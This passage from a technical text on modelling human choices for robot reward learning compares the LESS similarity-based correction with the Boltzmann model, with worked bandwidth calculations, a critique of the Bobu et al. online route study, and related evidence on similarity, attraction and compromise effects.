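$$s(\phi,\phi') = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi-\phi'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The constant in front cancels out of the choice probabilities, so we can drop it. Two trajectories with the same features then have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls to 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

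Suppose the walker can choose between four equally good paths, one to the left of the table and three to the right, and the only feature is her sideways position as she passes. The left-hand path is at −1 m and the others are at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 m. With σ = 0.2 m, paths 10 cm apart have a similarity of 0.88, paths 20 cm apart 0.61, and paths 30 cm apart 0.32. The left-hand path has practically zero similarity to the others. The densities are therefore 1 for the left-hand path and 2.21, 2.49 and 1.93 for the right-hand paths. Dividing each path's weight by its density gives the left-hand path a probability of 42.1 per cent and the right-hand paths 19.1, 16.9 and 21.8 per cent.

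The bandwidth changes this answer a good deal:

| σ (m) | P(left) | Criterion as printed | Leave-one-out criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26.6% | 8.6 | −804 |
| 0.2 | 42.1% | 5.1 | −46.7 |
| 0.5 | 48.5% | 2.2 | −6.7 |
| 1.2 | 39.4% | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 27.4% | −2.9 | −4.2 |

(The last two columns belong to the methods for choosing σ described below.)

### What happens at very small and very large bandwidths

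On this menu, a very small or very large σ gives the Boltzmann model's 25 per cent. Every path has a density of 1 when σ is very small, because it resembles only itself, and a density of 4 when σ is very large, because it fully resembles all four. Either way the densities are equal, so they cancel. Both extremes also recover the Boltzmann model on any other finite menu whose trajectories have distinct features, so the correction works only at bandwidths between the spacing of neighbouring paths and the spread of the whole menu. Exact duplicates are the exception, because they stay similar however small σ becomes.

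When the options form a continuum, a small bandwidth has a different effect. As σ grows, $s$ becomes the same for every pair, $D$ becomes constant and the model is Boltzmann over trajectories. As σ shrinks, LESS's weighting of feature space goes from roughly even to exactly even. The probability density over feature space is then proportional to $e^{\beta R(\phi)}$ at every point that some trajectory can reach, and trajectories with the same features are equally likely. If the indifferent driver's menu volume is measured in speed and the feature is braking distance, the probability of driving below half the top speed falls from 0.5 at a very large bandwidth to 0.25 at a very small one.

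When a sample approximates the continuum, σ has to be large enough for most trajectories to have neighbours within it. This gets harder with each added feature. If 1,000 trajectories are spread evenly over a unit range of each feature, a box with sides of 0.2 contains about 200 trajectories with one feature, 40 with two and 8 with three. With five features it contains 0.3 on average, so at that bandwidth the typical trajectory has no neighbour and LESS has nothing to correct.

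### A bandwidth cannot make up for a missing feature

In the room with a half-metre gap to the left of the table and three metres of floor to the right, the uncorrected model gives a probability of one seventh to going left. Suppose the table is a metre wide, all paths are equally good, and the options include every sideways position on either side. The next table lists the LESS predictions when sideways position is the only feature, and when the modeller adds a feature for which side of the table the path takes, which makes left and right paths completely dissimilar.

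| σ (m) | P(left), position only | P(left), position and side |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 27.1% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 48.1% |
| very large | 14.3% | 50.0% |

If position is the only feature, no bandwidth gives the left side a probability above about 30 per cent. A σ wide enough to make all the paths on the right similar to one another also makes them similar to the paths on the left of the table. If the walker thinks of the room as having two ways through, the model needs a feature for which side a path is on, scaled so that the two sides are many bandwidths apart.

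### Choosing the bandwidth from the menu

Bobu and colleagues choose σ by maximum likelihood. Apart from constants that do not affect the maximum, their criterion is

$$\hat\sigma = \arg\max_\sigma \sum_{i}\ln\sum_{j} s_\sigma(\phi_i,\phi_j),$$

where $i$ and $j$ both run over all the sampled trajectories. The idea is standard in statistics: put a small Gaussian hill on every sampled point, add the hills up to get a density, and choose the width that makes the sample most probable.

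As printed, this criterion has no maximum. The inner sum includes $j = i$, the similarity of a trajectory to itself, which equals $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. Since the other terms are never negative,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{j} s_\sigma(\phi_i,\phi_j) \;\ge\; -N\ln\bigl(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\bigr),$$

and the right-hand side grows without bound as σ goes to zero. Each point explains itself perfectly with an infinitely narrow hill. On the walker's four paths the criterion rises from −2.9 at σ = 3 m to 8.6 at 5 cm, and it would keep rising. Taken literally, then, the rule picks a σ of zero, and on a finite sample with distinct features that is the Boltzmann model again.

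The usual repair is to leave each trajectory out of its own sum:

$$\hat\sigma = \arg\max_\sigma \sum_{i}\ln\sum_{j\neq i} s_\sigma(\phi_i,\phi_j).$$

The criterion is now very low when σ is very small, because a trajectory whose neighbours are all many bandwidths away is treated as almost impossible. It also falls when σ is very large, so it peaks in between, unless every trajectory has an exact duplicate. For the four paths, the peak is at about 1.2 m.

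It is not clear which version produced the published results. The project page, *Robot Models of Human Behavior*, lists the paper and a talk but no code. LESS and Boltzmann gave different results in the experiments, so the program must have used a σ above zero. It may have left out the self-similarity terms, searched only a fixed range of σ values, or stopped at a local peak, which the printed criterion can have when the menu is large.

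The constant in the printed Gaussian also affects which bandwidth is selected, although it does not affect choice probabilities for a fixed bandwidth. The printed constant is for a single feature, but with $d$ features a proper density needs $(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})^{-d}$. For two trajectories at a distance $r$, the leave-one-out criterion peaks at $\sigma = r/\sqrt d$ with the proper constant and at $\sigma = r$ with the printed one, so with four features the printed constant doubles the bandwidth.

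Even in its repaired form, this method fits σ to how the options on the menu are distributed. The value of 1.2 m is much larger than the spacing of the right-hand paths because the lone left-hand path is two metres from its nearest neighbour, and a small σ would give it almost no estimated density. Isolated trajectories, which the Boltzmann model undercounts, therefore raise σ until they count as similar to the others. The best bandwidth for estimating a density also shrinks as the sample grows, typically in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the sample size when there is one feature. Going from 10 trajectories to 1,000 would cut it by about 60 per cent, even though the walker's idea of which paths are alike would not have changed.

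It is better to estimate σ from the person's own choices. An experimenter can offer one path on each side, then add a second right-hand path at a distance $r$ from the first. The density of the first right-hand path rises from 1 to $1+s$, so the log-odds of choosing the left path over it rise by $\ln(1+s)$. If $r$ is 0.3 m and the measured shift is 0.47, then $s = e^{0.47}-1 = 0.6$, and solving the Gaussian for σ gives 0.30 m. Measuring the shift precisely takes many choices, but the resulting σ describes the person and does not depend on how many trajectories a program drew.

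### The edges of a range

LESS doubles the weight of options at the limits of any feature, just as it does for a path along a wall. Suppose the driver is indifferent between all speeds from 0 to 1, speed is the only feature and σ is 0.1. The model then predicts that she drives in the fastest tenth of the range 13.4 per cent of the time, and in the slowest tenth equally often, whereas a uniform distribution would give each 10 per cent. The effect compounds across features, so where three reach their extremes together, the density is about one eighth of that in the interior and the weight is about eight times as large.

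The extra weight on speeds near 1 depends on where the modeller ends the menu. If she extends the range to 1.2 and gives all the added speeds a terrible reward, the driver's real options are the same as before, but the region of low density moves up to 1.2, where nobody drives, and the extra weight near 1 disappears. A real preference for extremes would not vanish because the modeller had listed some options that the driver never takes. The extra weight is therefore not a sound prediction about people, even if they do lump similar options together and driving flat out stands out because it has fewer near-equivalents than driving at a middling speed.

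In density estimation, statisticians call this effect boundary bias. A standard correction divides each density by the share of the Gaussian that falls inside the range, which makes the driver's speeds equally likely again. But it would also undo what LESS does for the narrow gap beside the walker's table. When an interval of length $L$ is several bandwidths long, its total weight under LESS is proportional to about $L + 1.17\sigma$, where the second term comes entirely from the two ends. With σ = 0.1 m, the half-metre gap counts as 0.62 m and the three-metre floor as 3.12 m, which gives the gap the 16.5 per cent listed in the table. Correcting for the boundaries removes the second term and returns the prediction to one seventh.

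When position is the feature, the same calculation puts undue weight on a driver's top speed and desirable weight on a narrow gap. A modeller can reduce the first effect and keep the second by choosing a feature that separates the groups she cares about, such as the side of the table, and checking that no important prediction depends on options within about one bandwidth of a limit.

### When the robot's features are not the person's

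Bobu and colleagues simulated a person who judged the similarity of trajectories partly by their average x and y positions, and a robot whose similarity function left out both features. The robot still inferred rewards better with LESS than with the Boltzmann model (p < .001).

They advise taking this result with a "grain of salt". One reason for caution is that the simulated person did group similar trajectories together, as LESS assumes, so the robot had the right kind of model with an incomplete list of features. A missing feature can also make LESS predict worse than the Boltzmann model. Suppose the walker can choose between one route with features (6, 1) and three separate corridors with features (9, 2), all with a reward of −3. If she sees the corridors as different places, she takes the single route 25 per cent of the time, as the Boltzmann model predicts. A LESS model that doesn't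 include the corridors' locations treats them as copies of one route and predicts 50 per cent. A small p-value is evidence that the advantage in the simulated case was not due to chance, but it doesn't measure how often real omissions resemble that case.

### Learning similarity from people's judgements

Instead of guessing which features people use, a modeller can ask them what looks alike. People are better at relative judgements than at putting a number on similarity, so Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show someone three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. A neural network then learns to turn each trajectory into a vector φ so that the squared distance $d$ between vectors agrees with the answers. For a pair $A$ and $P$ that the person put together and an odd one out $N$, the penalty is

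$$\max\bigl(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\bigr),$$

plus the same expression with $A$ and $P$ swapped. The penalty is zero once the odd one out is further away than the partner by at least the margin α. For instance, if the similar pair is at a squared distance of 1, the third trajectory is at 4 from one of them and 1.5 from the other, and α is 1, the penalties are 0 and 0.5, and training pushes the third trajectory away from the nearer one.

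One of their two simulated tasks used a seven-jointed arm, with each trajectory represented as a list of 2,037 numbers. The simulated person judged trajectories by only four features: the hand's distance from the table, whether it was upright, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. In simulation, the learned vectors matched the true features better than those from methods that learn without similarity judgements, and rewards built on them generalised better. A user study also found a significant but much smaller benefit. The researchers think this was partly because arm movements are hard to compare on a screen. Some participants also struggled to weigh one feature against another, so their answers may have reflected which movements they liked as well as which they thought similar.

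LESS could use the learned distance directly in its Gaussian, but the study does not test this. It learns rewards from choices between two trajectories, where LESS and Boltzmann make the same predictions. The answers also don't determine the bandwidth σ, which has to be set another way, because they only show which distances are larger, and the overall scale depends partly on the margin α.

Later work extends the idea to other kinds of data. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) defines a robot's and a person's representations as matching when they order the distances between videos in the same way. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) learns a representation from triplet queries, then holds it fixed while learning a reward. These queries are about preferences, which is a drawback for LESS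 because a person may like two paths equally without seeing them as the same path.

Descriptions in words avoid that confusion to some extent. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) places trajectories and comparative phrases in one learned space, where "move faster" describes how two trajectories differ, whether or not the speaker wants more speed. The largest collection of similarity judgements is about pictures. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) uses 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 images of objects, and also models how uncertain people are about each answer. There seems to be no comparable dataset for the movements of arms or cars, and collecting one would be slow, since watching a trajectory takes much longer than looking at a picture.

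A more basic difficulty is that the similarity of two things may depend on what else is on offer. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, asked people which of several foods was most similar to a target food. When a strawberry was offered alongside a kiwi and a raspberry, more people chose the kiwi, and when a pear was offered instead of the strawberry, more chose the raspberry. Similarity judgements therefore violate IIA, just as ordinary choices do. The violations were as strong in randomly composed questions as in ones designed to produce them. The typical disturbance was modest, at about 14 per cent of the spread of the similarity scores, so a fixed function $s$ may be good enough for many purposes. But LESS assumes that $s(\phi,\phi')$ is the same on every menu, and modellers who collect judgements on one menu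 should be wary of using them on a very different one.

### Fitting β instead of assuming it

Many researchers set β to one, either explicitly or by leaving it out. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fit it to data instead. They first tell the person which reward to pursue and watch what she does. Because the reward is known, its scale is no longer tangled up with β, and the estimate is the value that makes her choices most likely:

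$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_k\Bigl[\beta R(o_k) - \ln\sum_{\bar o} e^{\beta R(\bar o)}\Bigr],$$

where $o_k$ is her $k$-th choice. At the maximum, the model's average reward equals hers. Suppose the walker, told to value left, right and over at −3, −4 and −5, goes left eight times out of ten and right twice. Her average reward is −3.2, and the β that reproduces it is 1.7.

Near-duplicate options also distort this estimate. If the menu lists the right side three times, the Boltzmann model predicts more trips to the right, so only two such trips make the walker look more careful than she is. The same ten walks now give a β of 2.5, while LESS, with the three listings treated as fully similar, still gives 1.7. Extra listings on the left, the best side, would instead make the Boltzmann estimate too low. Modellers should therefore fit β with the same similarity function and bandwidth they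 will use to infer rewards, and refit it if they change either.

Ghosal and colleagues compared fitted values of β with a default of β = 1 in small grid worlds. They fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. Fitting helped most when the simulated person was very noisy. Setting β too high did much more damage than setting it too low, because at a high β a single mistake counts against the true reward almost as heavily as it would under perfect rationality. If the walker goes right once, the likelihood of the true reward is 24.5 per cent at β = 1, 4.7 per cent at β = 3 and about 0.005 per cent at β = 10.

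They also offer a proof that assuming a low β does little harm when the person chooses perfectly, since the true reward then fits best at any β. The proof leaves out the normaliser, which differs between candidate rewards, and the claim is not true in general. If someone always goes left, a reward with ten times the true weights explains this better than the true reward does, because it makes left almost certain. That reward leads to the same plan, so the error matters little in this example. Their advice to guess a low β when in doubt rests mainly on the simulations.

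People also err in ways that no β describes. In further simulations, fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of a trajectory. It did not help when they were too optimistic about what would happen, and in many cases a model of the actual bias did much better than any β. In a user study with seven participants, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, but showed no benefit for comparisons between two trajectories, which participants answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, but the difference fits the idea that β depends on the task and interface as much as on the person.

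It is safer to fit β to demonstrations than to comparisons between two paths. Comparisons under a known reward give an estimate of β that doesn't depend on σ, because the densities cancel when there are only two options. But if people are more careful when comparing two paths than when walking one, that estimate is too high for demonstrations, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The value of σ should be fixed first, using choices among equally good paths, where β has no effect.

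A single β may be too coarse, because the walker might be careful beside the table and careless in the open. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the state. One person's behaviour is then not enough to distinguish what she values from where she is skilled, so the method uses several people who share a reward but differ in skill. So far it has been tested only on simulated grid-world agents, whose parameters it recovered fairly well. Lerner planned experiments on human data but did not run them.

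## Testing the model against human choices

In a 2020 online study, Bobu and colleagues tested whether people choose as LESS predicts. This seems to be the only direct comparison of LESS and the Boltzmann model on human choices, and it appears not to have been replicated.

### The online study

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and picked a route from start to goal. The instructions were to keep the route short and avoid the obstacle. The control menu had one good route on the left and one on the right. These were mirror images in the same colour, so that the number of turns or the distance from the obstacle would not affect the choice. A third, longer route went through the obstacle and served as an attention check. The researchers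 excluded three people who failed it.

The second menu added two more routes on the right, with the same colour, length and number of turns as the original right-hand route. Forty people saw only the control menu, and 37 saw only the larger one.

In the control group, 19 of 40 people (47.5 per cent) went left. Their odds of left against right, $\lambda = 19/21 \approx 0.905$, replace the unknown rewards. If the three right-hand routes are equally good, the Boltzmann model predicts that $\lambda/(\lambda+3)$, or 23 per cent, of people go left on the larger menu. For LESS, Bobu and colleagues gave the left route a density of 1 and each right-hand route a density of 3. The three right-hand routes together then count as one option, so the prediction stays at 47.5 per cent.

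On the larger menu, 15 of 37 people (41 per cent) went left. The Boltzmann model predicts 8.6 people on the left and 28.4 on the right. A chi-square test squares the difference between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count and sums the results. For the Boltzmann model this gives 6.27. If the model's prediction were right, chance would produce a value at least this large in about one in 80 studies (p < .05). For LESS the test gives 0.72 (p = 0.4), which is well within the range of chance.

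A small study can miss a large error, so finding no difference in a test doesn't show that a prediction is correct. Bobu and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which bounds how far the true probabilities could plausibly be from the predicted ones. They had no prior view on how large a gap would matter, so they looked for the smallest bound that the data support at the 5 per cent level, which was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for the Boltzmann model. These bounds are distances between lists of probabilities. With two outcomes, dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives the difference in the share going left, which is about 16 percentage points for LESS and 28 for the Boltzmann model. The study therefore supports the LESS prediction only to within about 16 points.

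The results were weaker when the researchers compared all four good routes separately. The chi-square statistic was 9.72 for the Boltzmann model (p < .05) and 5.76 for LESS (p = 0.12), and the equivalence bounds moved closer together, to 0.36 and 0.29. Both models predict an even split among the three right-hand routes, but people favoured the one that spends longest in the rightmost column of the grid. Bobu and colleagues suggest that some feature missing from the models, such as distance from the obstacle, explains this preference.

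### How much 77 choices can settle

A 95 per cent interval for 15 out of 37 is 26 to 57 per cent. It contains the LESS prediction and just excludes the Boltzmann prediction of 23 per cent, which is consistent with the published test.

But 23 per cent is itself an estimate, because it depends on the 40 people in the control group. The interval for their 47.5 per cent runs from 33 to 63 per cent, and the Boltzmann prediction for the larger menu accordingly runs from 14 to 36 per cent. The chi-square test treats the control share as exact. A test that allows for chance in both groups compares the change in log-odds with its standard error. The log-odds of going left fell by 0.28 between the menus, whereas the Boltzmann model predicts a fall of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The standard error is

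$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{19}+\tfrac{1}{21}+\tfrac{1}{15}+\tfrac{1}{22}} \approx 0.46,$$

so the result is 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction (p ≈ 0.08) and 0.6 from that of LESS. The data still favour LESS, but the evidence against the Boltzmann model is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The uneven split on the right adds to the uncertainty. The published statistics fit only two ways of dividing the 22 right-hand choices, either 12, 5 and 5 or 11, 8 and 3. The unevenness could be chance (p ≈ 0.11). If it reflects a real preference and the favourite was the original right-hand route, the added routes were less attractive than the calculation assumed. A Boltzmann model that allows for this treats the right side as about two options and predicts that 31 to 33 per cent go left. A sample of 37 choices is too small to distinguish that from the observed 41 per cent. If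 the favourite was an added route, the Boltzmann model does about as badly as before, or worse.

Differences between people are a more serious problem, because each participant made only one choice. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a group can violate IIA even when every member satisfies it. Suppose that everyone follows the Boltzmann model exactly and likes all the right-hand routes equally. On the control menu, half the participants go left nine times out of ten and the other half go right nine times out of ten, so the group splits evenly. On the larger menu, the first half go left with probability $9/(9+3)$, or 75 per cent, and the second half with probability $1/(1+27)$, or 3.6 per cent. The average is 39 per cent, close to the observed 41, although nobody in this group treats similar routes as one option. A Boltzmann model fitted to the whole group would predict 25 per cent. Preferences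 that strong may be unlikely for two mirror-image routes on a screen, but the study cannot rule them out.

### Which part of LESS the study tested

Bobu and colleagues set the densities to 1 and 3, which left most of LESS untested. They did not compute a similarity function from the routes' features or choose a bandwidth, and the menu was a short list of drawn routes instead of a continuum. Nested logit also predicts 47.5 per cent if the right-hand routes are in one group with a correlation near one, and deleting the two added routes gives the same prediction. The study is therefore evidence that people group similar routes, but it gives no reason to prefer LESS to the other corrections.

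The observed share is also compatible with partial grouping. If each pair of right-hand routes has a similarity $f$, the right side counts as $3/(1+2f)$ options:

| Similarity $f$ | Right side counts as | Predicted share going left | Chi-square against 15 of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Boltzmann) | 3 options | 23.2% | 6.27 |
| 0.25 | 2 options | 31.2% | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 options | 37.6% | 0.13 |
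| 0.65 | 1.3 options | 41.0% | 0.00 |
| 1 (as tested) | 1 option | 47.5% | 0.72 |

(As in the published test, the last column treats the control share as exact.)

A similarity of about 0.65 fits best, which is plausible for routes that are alike but visibly different. However, once the uncertainty in both groups is included, the 95 per cent interval covers every similarity from 0 to 1, so the estimate is almost meaningless as a measurement. A study of this design would need about 60 people on each menu to distinguish complete grouping from none with 80 per cent power, and nearly 400 on each to distinguish complete grouping from a similarity of 0.5.

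### The similarity effect in other experiments

Other work also supports the idea that people group similar options. Adding an option that resembles $x$ but not $y$ lowers the odds of $x$ against $y$. Psychologists call this the similarity effect, a name that Gul and colleagues credit to Tversky's 1972 work. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak found early evidence of it in 1963. *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model* (Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid, 2014) lists it as one of the three best-known experimental departures from Luce's rule, with Debreu's music listener as the standard illustration. LESS predicts the direction of this effect whenever its similarity function agrees with the chooser's.

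Similarity also matters when there are only two options, a case where LESS does not help. Carroll and De Soete, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, give the example of someone who is indifferent between holidays in Hawaii and Acapulco. Offered Hawaii or Hawaii plus one dollar, she always takes the dollar. Any model where the odds depend only on the difference in reward must then predict that she always chooses Hawaii plus a dollar over Acapulco, because the difference is again one dollar. In reality, the dollar would hardly affect her choice between the two places.

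For two options, LESS gives the Boltzmann probabilities, so its predictions are wrong in the same way. If she takes Hawaii plus a dollar over plain Hawaii 99 per cent of the time, both models predict that she will also take it over Acapulco 99 per cent of the time. Similarly, a walker could reliably pick the shorter of two neighbouring paths but remain undecided between left and right. Carroll and De Soete illustrate their alternative models with data that Rumelhart and Greeno collected in 1971 on choices between pairs of celebrities. One alternative lets the weight a person puts on each feature vary from one choice to the next. The dollar then determines the choice between two identical holidays, but the choice between Hawaii and Acapulco depends on the shifting weights.

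### Measuring violations of IIA

A broader approach tests IIA without specifying in advance which options are alike. In their surveys of food images, Corrêa and colleagues gave each food a single score for its similarity to a target and fitted the scores to the answers to all the questions about that target. If IIA holds, one set of scores should fit the answers to every question, apart from chance variation. They measured the misfit with a chi-square statistic summed over all targets. They also ran a Bayesian check, simulating new answers from the fitted model and recording how often these fit as badly as the real ones.

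The first survey had 207 participants and 19 usable pairs of questions, which the researchers wrote to provoke violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), following an experiment that Tversky published in 1977. The second had 500 randomly composed questions, with an average of 30 answers each. The answers to both surveys violated IIA. The chi-square test gave overall p-values of 0.000015 for the first survey and 0.00002 for the second. The Bayesian check gave 0.041 and 0.0056, so its evidence is noticeably weaker for the first survey.

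The strongest violation, in which a strawberry shifted choices from the raspberry to the kiwi, fits the similarity effect if the strawberry competes mainly with the other red fruit. A density correction would move the odds in the same direction. However, these participants judged which food looked most like a target, and they may group options differently when choosing what they want.

Corrêa and colleagues also checked whether differences between people could explain the violations. They scored each of 148 participants on how improbable their answers were, given everyone's answers, and compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the gap expected if everyone were alike. The gap was larger than expected (p = 0.03), but removing one participant raised the p-value to 0.27, so they attribute the violations to the menus. They had expected little variation because similarity judgements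 are less subjective than preferences. A study of preferred routes cannot assume this, so the check is more important there.

Simulations give an idea of how much data such tests need. With 100 targets, five questions per target and 30 answers per question (15,000 answers), the chi-square test detected random shifts in the scores once the standard deviation of the shifts reached about 0.2, compared with 2 for the scores themselves. Grouping predicts a much larger shift for three similar routes, up to 1.10 in log-odds, so a route experiment can be smaller, but 77 answers are still very few.

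### When a similar option helps its neighbour

Two other effects go in the opposite direction to what LESS predicts. One is the attraction effect of decoys, which Huber, Payne and Puto described in 1982. Echenique and colleagues cite a study in a British grocery shop, where 19 per cent of customers chose a cheap local brand of baked beans over Heinz. When the researchers added a more expensive version of the local brand, the share choosing the cheap one rose to 33 per cent.

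In another of their examples, 43 per cent of people chose a Panasonic microwave oven and 57 per cent an Emerson. When a second Panasonic was added at a worse deal, 60 per cent chose the first Panasonic, 27 per cent the Emerson and 13 per cent the second Panasonic. The odds of choosing the first Panasonic over the Emerson rose from 0.75 to 2.2. The Boltzmann model keeps these odds at 0.75. LESS lowers them, because the second Panasonic raises the density around the first. With a similarity of 0.8 between the two Panasonics and none between the brands, LESS predicts odds of 0.42. Changing the bandwidth can't fix this, because an added option can only raise the density of its neighbours.

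The compromise effect creates a similar problem. Simonson, in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that a brand tends to gain customers when it becomes the middle option, and suggested that people unsure of their preferences pick the option they can best justify. In a later experiment that Echenique and colleagues describe, people split evenly between a basic camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When a third camera at $470 was added, 57 per cent chose the middle one and only 22 per cent the basic one. LESS tends to predict the reverse, because the middle option has a neighbour on each side. If each neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.5 and the two extremes have none, LESS predicts odds of 0.75 for the middle camera against the basic one, while the observed odds were 2.6.

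A route that passes an obstacle at a moderate distance is also a middle option, between a route that passes close to it and one that stays far away. LESS lowers the middle route's probability, whereas a person who avoids extremes would choose it more often. It is unclear which effect is stronger for routes. The compromise effect may itself result from how experimenters present the options, which is the explanation Mochon and Frederick give in a 2012 marketing study cited by Echenique and colleagues.

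The attraction effect is well known, but it does not appear in every kind of choice. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with products that people could see or taste, and found the effect in none of them. In one, people chose between cherry and grape drinks, and adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share choosing normal grape from 53 to 39 per cent (p = .06). The effect did appear when the researchers described options in numbers. For example, adding a slightly worse gamble raised the share choosing a risky gamble from 14 to 28 per cent when they stated the chances as percentages, but only from 24 to 26 per cent when they showed the same chances as the shaded part of a wheel.

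Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate several earlier studies that had found the effect with more realistic options, including *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013), which had presented it as a general feature of human choice. These failures are mildly encouraging for LESS, because people usually see paths instead of reading a table of their features. But *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (Brendl, 2023) proposes that images can produce the effect when people perceive the relevant attribute as a magnitude, such as length or brightness. A path's length and its distance from an obstacle are both magnitudes, so the effect may still appear in choices between paths.

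The online study's results also have a rival explanation. According to *Perceptual Focus Effects in Choice*, adding inferior options to a menu can shift choices towards whichever option stands out visually. Bobu and colleagues added equally good routes, not inferior ones, but the single route on the left does stand out beside the cluster of three on the right. Some people may have picked it for that reason, without treating the other three as one option.

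### A stronger test

A better experiment would take the procedure for estimating the bandwidth from choices, in which the experimenter adds a second right-hand route, and repeat it at several distances. The log-odds of left against the original right-hand route should rise by $\ln(1+s)$ under LESS and stay the same under the Boltzmann model. With a Gaussian similarity function and a bandwidth of 0.3 m, the predictions are:

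| Distance of the added route (m) | Similarity | Shift in log-odds, LESS | P(left), LESS | P(left), Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 36.2% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 33.6% | 33.3% |

The experimenter should fit the bandwidth on some of the distances and test the model's predictions on the rest. A gradual decline would support a graded similarity function, while a sudden drop would suggest that people sort routes into groups.

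Every participant should see every menu several times, so that each person serves as their own control. This would distinguish grouping from a mixture of people who strongly prefer going left and people who strongly prefer going right. With 100 people making 20 choices from each menu, the standard error of the shift at 0.3 m would be about 0.07 if all choices were independent. They won't be entirely independent, because people remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, as Carroll and De Soete warn. Rotating and mirroring the grid between trials would make it harder to repeat earlier answers, and mirroring would also keep a preference for one side of the screen from being mistaken for grouping.

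The added routes must be as attractive as the original. The experimenter can check this for each person with separate two-option trials, in which similarity has no effect under LESS. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* describes a similar precaution in an experiment on gambles, where the researchers calibrated the extreme options to be about as attractive as the main ones. Paying participants according to a stated reward, such as a bonus for each square saved, would give the experimenter more control over what they are trying to achieve.

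Some trials should recreate the clipped-table case by adding a right-hand route that hardly anyone takes. The Boltzmann model predicts almost no change in the share going left, LESS predicts an increase, and an attraction effect would produce a decrease. An increase would strongly support the density correction, because counting neighbours regardless of their reward is one of the least plausible parts of LESS.

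The experiment also needs trials with a continuous menu, in which people draw their own path across a room. If all paths are equally good and the gap on the left is again half a metre wide, a Boltzmann model that weights positions evenly predicts that the share going left rises from 14 to 33 per cent when the floor on the right narrows from 3 m to 1 m. LESS predicts about 50 per cent in both rooms if its similarity function treats paths on the same side as alike and paths on different sides as dissimilar. The program should not penalise a drawn line that touches the table, because a penalty would give people a good reason to avoid the narrow gap. Comparing rooms of different widths would then measure how much the space on each side affects people's choices.

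## Inferring a reward from demonstrations with the corrected model

Roboticists who infer rewards from demonstrations still mostly use the Boltzmann model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, treats demonstrations as Boltzmann choices among trajectories and does not correct for similar options. Its reward is linear in features. Using LESS instead adds one calculation and changes how much we learn about the reward from each choice.

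### From a sampled menu to a posterior

The observer starts with a list of candidate rewards, usually a grid of weight vectors $\theta$, and gives each a prior probability. A sample of $N$ trajectories stands in for the menu. For each sampled trajectory $\xi_j$, the observer computes the feature vector $\phi_j$ and the density $D_j$, its total similarity to the sample. The densities do not depend on $\theta$, so one pass is enough. With 1,000 trajectories it takes about half a million comparisons. For each candidate reward, the observer then adds up the exponentiated rewards of the sample, each divided by its density, and combines the result with the $K$ demonstrations:

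$$Z(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\xi_j)}}{D_j}, \qquad P(\theta \mid \text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_\theta(\xi_k)\bigr)}{Z(\theta)^K}.$$

Setting every $D_j$ to one gives the Boltzmann posterior in the form that *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) uses. Both this posterior and the corrected one assume that the person chose each demonstration separately.

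The sample should include the demonstrations. Otherwise, a demonstration can have a higher reward than everything in the normaliser. Its computed probability then exceeds one and keeps growing with the weights, which pushes the posterior towards the largest weights on the grid. Small samples make this likely, since a careful human movement will usually have a higher reward than ten random ones.

### How much one choice reveals

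Suppose the walker has one path to the left of the table and three to the right, and she sees the three as one option. The observer sets $\beta$ to 1 and considers two equally probable rewards. Either she is indifferent between the sides, or a right-hand path is worth 1 more to her than the left-hand path.

| Candidate reward | Boltzmann, left | Boltzmann, each right-hand path | LESS, left | LESS, each right-hand path |
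|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Values right by 1 | 10.9% | 29.7% | 26.9% | 24.4% |

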